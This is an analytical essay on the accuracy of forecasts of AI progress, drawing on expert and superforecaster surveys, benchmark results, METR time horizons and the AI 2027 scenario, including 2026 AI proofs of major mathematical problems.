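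The participants knew about trend extrapolation and often chose to discount it. One question asked how much computation would be needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a 2012 system. Over seven years, researchers had improved the efficiency of this training 44-fold, or about 72% a year. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar) reports that the superforecasters' predictions for 2024 to 2030 imply annual gains of 23% to 58%, and the experts' imply 41% to 70%, all below the past rate. One team's notes argued that a 44-fold gain was hard to sustain and that growth like that usually slows. Expecting a slowdown is reasonable for most trends, and the tournament's climate results show why a forecaster might be careful, but it tends to produce forecasts that are too slow when the trend continues.

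### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers hoped that short-run questions would help settle the much larger disagreement over long-run danger. Domain experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's mind.

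The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore gives little support for treating the Olympiad result as a victory for the people most worried about AI. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

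The lack of correlation doesn't show that the superforecasters were right either. Someone could score well on accuracy mainly through questions about nuclear weapons and energy, which would be a poor test of their judgement about AI. A better test would compare long-run views with accuracy on AI questions alone, but it would rest on only four outcomes.

Inconsistent answers in a survey after the tournament are another reason to be wary of the long-run numbers. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The experts' median estimate was 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later date cannot have the lower probability. The superforecasters' medians had the same fault on a smaller scale, at 3.75% and 3%. Participants had no financial stake in their survey answers, and differences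 in question wording may have affected them. Still, a regulator should not attach much meaning to the difference between 10% and 16% when the same group gave the higher figure for the earlier date.

Some of the disagreement can be tested in 2030. Participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

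### How much four questions can prove

AI progressed faster than both groups expected on all four AI questions. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) and about 1 in 500 by the domain experts'. On those figures, the superforecasters were poorly calibrated on AI.

But the questions were not independent, because one strong model can raise several scores at once. At the opposite extreme, the overall pace of progress alone would decide all four results, and progress fast enough for the gold medal would also produce the high benchmark scores. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of the gold medal, which superforecasters put at 2.3% (about 1 in 43) and experts at 8.6% (about 1 in 12).

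The evidence that the experts did better than the superforecasters weakens in the same way. The results favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if the questions are independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they share a single common cause. The true figure is in between, probably nearer the low end. The institute also chose these four results from a larger set of resolved questions about AI, so even the low figures may slightly overstate the case.

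Forecasters may well have expected slow progress in mathematics, reading and general knowledge alike because they underestimated spending on AI training. The median superforecaster predicted that the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of computing, and the median expert predicted $60 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that the figure had already reached $60 million in 2023. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for years. Another did not expect GPT-4 to be much larger than Chinchilla, because developers were running out of text to train on.

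Both groups also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper called this a massive underestimate and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who had checked the full tournament report replied that the experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after the discussions.

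## Surveys of AI researchers and the forecasts about mathematics

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months on it, but only a handful of AI experts answered some of its AI questions. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has thousands of respondents, who each spend about 15 minutes on it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The report on the first round became one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017.

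### Who answers the survey

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which about 18,500 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

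Respondents received $50 whatever they predicted, so they lost nothing by answering carelessly. The survey also underrepresented researchers in industry, who are the most likely to know about unreleased models. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that these researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, recommends in its *FAQ* treating the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

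Much of the survey concerns 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel or building a website that can take payments. Each respondent gets four of them, so each task has about 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

### How the answers become one curve

Half the respondents are given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half are given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability for each. Either way, each respondent provides three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average all the curves. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

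Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060, and another gives 10% by 2060, 50% by 2100 and 90% by 2200. Their probabilities for 2060 are 90% and 10%, which average to 50%, so the combined forecast's 50% date is 2060. That differs from both researchers' own 50% dates and from the midpoint of those dates, 2070.

Respondents who answer "never" permanently lower the average probability. The 2023 analysis treats "never" as 100 million years, so if a fifth of respondents gave that answer, the average could not pass 80% in any year relevant to planning. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the average curve for automating every occupation reaches 80% only in 2843.

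Fitting a gamma curve also distorts the answers, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters and usually can't match all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecasts hardly changed.

### 2047 or 2116?

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

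The two dates are hard to reconcile, since occupations consist of tasks. A machine that does everything a surgeon does, and does it better, can replace the surgeon. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is that the occupation group first had to think about particular jobs and name one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems too small to explain a 69-year gap.

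Even the earlier date depends on how AI Impacts worded the question. Respondents to the task question who were asked for years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while those who were asked for probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the difference must come from the wording.

Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers into a single forecast, using the median of the curves rather than their average. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends always quoting a range rather than the middle year alone. He also found that the 2047 date has had far more publicity than the 2116 date. A minister who hears only one of these dates will think human-level AI is a problem either for people now starting their careers or for their grandchildren, depending on the date.

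### Thirteen years in fourteen months

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines are better at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines are better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

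The 50% date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that period. It then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the 2023 survey, researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the newly added conferences, so the wider sample can't explain the change.

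A date that moves this fast is difficult to plan around. A regulator in 2022 that wanted a rule in force by the 50% date, and allowed four years to make it, would have planned to begin in 2056. Just over a year later, the same method would have given a start date of 2043.

Forecasts for the specific tasks were steadier. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Among respondents who supplied years, the date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel came forward by about six years, evidently because of ChatGPT. The equivalent date for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal did not change.

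The survey also contains evidence that some forecasts were too early. AI Impacts had asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and by 2023 researchers had moved 15 of those dates later, along with the dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. Not all of these milestones had missed their predicted dates by 2023, but researchers now expected them to. So the typical AI researcher does not underestimate everything, and the much larger errors about mathematics need a separate explanation.

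### Solving a famous problem by 2054

In 2023 AI Impacts added a task to its survey that no AI had come near completing. Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, the system had to solve one "without more input from humans". The examples included the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem or produce publishable theorems.

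AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers. By then DeepMind's systems had reached silver level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem was still about 2054, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

AI solved one in less than two years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points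 out that this result would have been huge news on any other day. The same day, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. A formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from that estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A version in ordinary mathematical prose would have taken more than 250,000 pages.

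The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. They confirmed that the formal statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, using a version that experts in number theory had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. These checks don't require anyone to understand the argument, and it may take mathematicians years to extract the ideas from the code.

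### Does the Riemann proof count?

The survey's milestone has to be reached "without more input from humans", and Alpöge gave a lot of input. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months. A strict judge would call this a collaboration and say the milestone is still open.

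OpenAI's results are better evidence that AI has reached this milestone. The company released 377 of them in October, and most came from a single prompt, as Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The survey question required only a long-standing problem from a list like the Millennium problems, and at least one of the 377 seems very likely to qualify.

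On that reading, the forecast of 2054 is about 28 years too late. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition of "feasible", because a task becomes feasible up to a year before a lab finishes it. Even if the strict judge is right, the forecast looks bad, because defending it would mean arguing that AI can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but will need a mathematician's guidance on every such problem for nearly three more decades.

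### What the LEAP panel expected

The survey's format could explain the error, since respondents had a few minutes, no reward for accuracy and a question with no precise resolution rule. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its LEAP panel to avoid these problems. Panel members get background data and detailed resolution rules, and their rewards depend on a proper scoring rule. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

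LEAP's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, and 12 of them had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Among participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people the institute first set out to recruit. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of participants, compared with 18% of that original group. The institute corrected for these differences by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the weighting made no substantial difference to any result.

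LEAP's question about mathematics was also easier for AI to satisfy. AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one, so the Riemann proof clearly counts, however much credit Alpöge deserves. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of meeting this condition by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

These forecasts imply a 50% date of about 2037 or 2038, so the panel was roughly 11 years too late. That is much better than the survey's error of 28 years, but some of the improvement must come from the easier question and some from forecasting at a later date. The LEAP experts had seen at least part of a year of rapid progress that the December 2024 respondents had not.

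The experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve the Navier–Stokes problem within a period of more than two years, and AI solved it after about one year. The solution alone does not make the forecast wrong, but if the experts spread their 10% evenly over the period, they gave only a 4% or 5% chance to a solution that early.

People who generally expected fast progress did no better on this question. Todd, a panel member, had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, but he gave a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict in July 2025 that AI would soon do mathematics like this, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but this was only one correct forecast.

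### FrontierMath

The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Its problems resemble ones that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on, but each has a known answer that a computer can check.

| FrontierMath | Score |
|---|---|
| Public's median forecast for 2030 | 50% |
| LEAP experts' median forecast for 2030 | 75% |
| Actual best score, end of 2025 | about 40% |
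| Actual best score, September 2026 | 94% |

The best model passed the experts' 2030 figure more than three years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected scores on the benchmark to reach 90%, the institute's threshold for saturation, by 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but models had passed that score a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a separate survey that forecast the FrontierMath score accurately. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Those forecasters were looking only one year ahead, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would have done over five years.

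The LEAP experts seem to have expected progress to slow down. OpenAI's o3 had brought the record to 24% before 2025 began, so models gained about 17 points during the year. At that pace they would have reached 75% around the end of 2027, well ahead of the experts' forecast. Instead they gained another 53 points in nine months. A forecast that extended the 2025 trend would also have been too slow, though by less than the panel's.

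### Too few cases to count

Forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before. For the Millennium problems they had almost no history to use, because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them.

Suppose a forecaster in autumn 2025 took that record at face value and assumed that solutions arrive at random, at an average of one every 25 years. The chance of at least one solution within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/25). Here are the results beside the LEAP experts' forecasts:

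| By the end of | One solution per 25 years | LEAP experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

The experts' forecasts for the first two dates, up to 2030, closely match what one would get by assuming that mathematicians would keep solving these problems at the old rate and that AI would help with whichever came next. On that assumption, AI wouldn't speed up mathematics until the 2030s. The match suggests that the experts may have reasoned this way, but it doesn't prove it.

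If solutions arrive at random, one success in 25 years is also reasonably consistent with any rate from one solution every four or five years to one every thousand years. And because a human achieved that success, it gave no information about how often an AI would succeed, which was what the question was about.

With so little to go on, the experts disagreed widely. Their median probability of a Millennium solution by 2030 was 20%, but a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave no more than 10%. For 2040, the top tenth gave 95% or more and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less. A regulator who looked only at the median would have concluded that a solution by 2030 was unlikely, and missed that a large minority of well-qualified people thought it could easily happen within five years. But the panel's results did not show which minority to believe.

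### The gap between known answers and new discoveries

Todd says he was wrong because he did not expect FrontierMath to be saturated so quickly, and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight.

This was reasonable to believe in 2025. Somebody has already solved each problem on FrontierMath, whereas an open problem may have no solution, or none short enough for a person to find. The best mathematicians have usually tried the obvious methods already, and there is no answer key to show a model whether it is getting closer. Past benchmarks could not be used to measure how much this mattered, because they all had answer keys. The Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 had the same limitation, because the people who set the problems knew how to solve them.

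The gap lasted months at most. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that same month. Proof checkers like Lean may be part of the reason, because models can use them to check whether an argument is valid even when nobody has proved the result before. Some of the gap may remain, since most of OpenAI's 377 results needed one prompt, but the Riemann hypothesis needed months of work from a mathematician who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student.

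## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026: accurate, too slow and too fast

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey and the experts on the LEAP panel were mostly forecasting several years ahead. Forecasters looking only one year ahead have done better, though a few have overestimated progress.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the answers, 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the AI Impacts respondents had put that milestone at 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely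 bad, such as human extinction.

| Question | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

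RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A score of 0 means the model has not improved on the code it started with, and 1 is the level human experts reached. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and OSWorld tests simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. These errors nearly cancelled out in the combined forecast.

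SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the group forecast too high a score. Participants had argued that companies trained their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were right and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%.

Only a little over a third of the AI Digest participants also gave 80% intervals. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of these intervals contained the result, so these forecasters were close to calibrated, but they were probably more careful than the rest of the group. Hypermind's forecasters were much further off in 2022, when both language-model results landed above their 90% intervals.

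Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the other participants did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Why the group missed on Cybench and revenue

Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which entrants find and exploit weaknesses in programs. The median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes from the few dozen written explanations. Some participants wrote about how hard the tasks were but didn't extend the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions could also help criminals and would bring unwelcome attention, but the companies published the scores.

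Participants also predicted OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, and it did both. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger, but it raised that rating too.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Annualised revenue scales a company's recent sales up to a full year, so a participant who thought the question meant total sales during 2025 would have answered too low. Epoch AI doubts that many made this mistake, since the survey itself gave annualised figures. A more plausible explanation is that the $4.7bn starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4bn. Many participants expected revenue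 to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4bn gives only $19.2bn, and revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

The same people thought public concern would be more than three times higher than it turned out to be. A government that waited for public pressure before acting would have felt very little in 2025, even as AI companies' sales grew faster than some of the keenest believers in AI had predicted.

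### How METR measures time horizons

Unlike MATH, METR's time horizon has no maximum score, because it measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve in which the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

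Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The model's odds are even at 8 hours, 2 to 1 at 4 hours (a 67% success rate) and 4 to 1 at 2 hours (80%). Its 80% time horizon is therefore 2 hours, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. A smaller b widens this gap.

People often read too much into these figures. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. The human testers have no prior experience with the tasks, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for someone who knows the project. A 50% time horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

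METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, but more recent growth has been faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. He had earlier seen fairly good arguments for even faster progress, with a horizon of perhaps 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over 2 hours.

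### Forecasts of time horizons in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest 50% time horizon was then about 5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress seemed to have sped up recently, she raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

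In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. Even at the slow long-run pace, that would become about 38 hours by the end of December, near the top of Cotra's range. At the 2025 pace, it would become about 65. Seven weeks after publishing her first guess, Cotra (2026) raised it to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 was hardly better than its predecessor, and at the high end it had already passed her forecast for December. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra relied more on those 14 tasks than on the 12-hour estimate, which she did not take literally. She also relied on examples from outside METR, such as AI agents writing a compiler (a program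 that translates code into a form a computer can run), a job that would take a person weeks or months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the LEAP panel answered similar questions between 20 April and 11 May, this time at 80% reliability.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
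| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while it was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and about 20 minutes below the experts'.

The forecasts for 8 hours seem to imply even slower progress. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or roughly nine months at the long-run pace, which puts the date in early 2027. The experts' date of 2030 makes sense only if they expected progress to slow sharply or doubted that the trend meant much. The superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts, the reverse of their positions on AI in the 2022 tournament.

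### Running out of long tasks

METR's measure has no ceiling in theory, but in practice METR needs tasks that are too hard for the models. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cotra's original median of 24 hours was above that limit, so METR could not have settled her forecast with those tasks.

METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and some whose answers a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, close to Greenblatt's figure for 2025. Progress on tasks that call for judgement is less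 clear. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Two outside analyses suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under one plausible kind of error. The data are therefore better for forecasting how fast horizons are growing than for judging whether a model has passed 24 hours.

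Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By 2025 the leading models' horizons had passed 30 minutes and were doubling faster than before, even though this pattern might have suggested that growth would slow.

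### A scenario that ran too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, whose 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU had been far too low, co-wrote AI 2027.

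In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company reaching a valuation of $500bn in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, or at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

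Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Neither estimate is very precise. In February, their averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, which they considered a worse guide.

Coding results were mixed. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their originally published curve, which contained an error. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI reached about $20bn a year in 2025, against a prediction of $18bn, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65bn a year, against a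 prediction of $38bn for the largest company.

The authors graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and 65% is not a flattering mark. Their colleagues also did fairly well against other forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. Lifland kept his rank private because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

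AI 2027 described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events. That can be much faster than a median forecast, which has even odds of being too early or too late. At the time of the grading, Lifland's median for AI taking over all coding was in the early 2030s.

The date error has been small so far. At 65% of the predicted pace, the world falls about four months behind the scenario each year. By contrast, progress on MATH came almost three years earlier than the 2021 forecast predicted. If the pace stayed at 65%, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 75% from about August 2027 to December 2028. But the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make the dates later, while AI that speeds up AI research would make them earlier.

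### The claim that AI is now ahead of the scenario

In February the authors found AI's contribution to AI research behind the scenario's schedule, but by November they thought it was ahead. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a level that the scenario reaches five months later.

This number is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If growth factors multiply, AI's contribution was a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and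 2.4 times.

Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help competitors. METR also thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts a great deal. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. He had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now expects such AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

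If METR is right, people known for predicting very fast progress still underestimated it on this measure, which covers only one company. That is compatible with overall progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, because AI that speeds up research today affects benchmarks and products only later.

### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks all of these forecasts start from the wrong measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate the 80% time horizons of the models those companies were using. The estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. The AI 2027 figures were more than 110 times longer at both.

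The index gave 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about 9 minutes.

METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. The horizon would have had to double about every five weeks to reach that figure from the 3 hours 6 minutes METR measured in May. Doubling every four months would have produced about 6 hours by September. That is still 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's objection still holds, though less strongly.

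OpenAI's data also show rapid improvement, depending on the reliability required. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help. The bottom two rows below are rough estimates calculated from those shares using METR's curve, treating 2–4 hour tasks as about 2.8 hours long and 4–8 hour tasks as about 5.7.

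| Inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, but the horizon at 80% barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie well outside the range of the data, though the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

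Some of those failures may have little to do with ability. Naam discusses one reply, that real work includes tasks that are impossible as set. If 15% of requests are missing a password or rest on a false assumption, an agent that completes 90% of the others succeeds on 77% of all requests and never reaches 80%, however short the tasks are. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

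Critics also told Naam that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The point about Anthropic matters most, because the AI Futures Project relied on evidence from Anthropic and Naam on evidence from the other two, so both could be right about the companies they studied. Naam blames Anthropic for the uncertainty, since it has published less detailed data than OpenAI and redacted METR's assessment.

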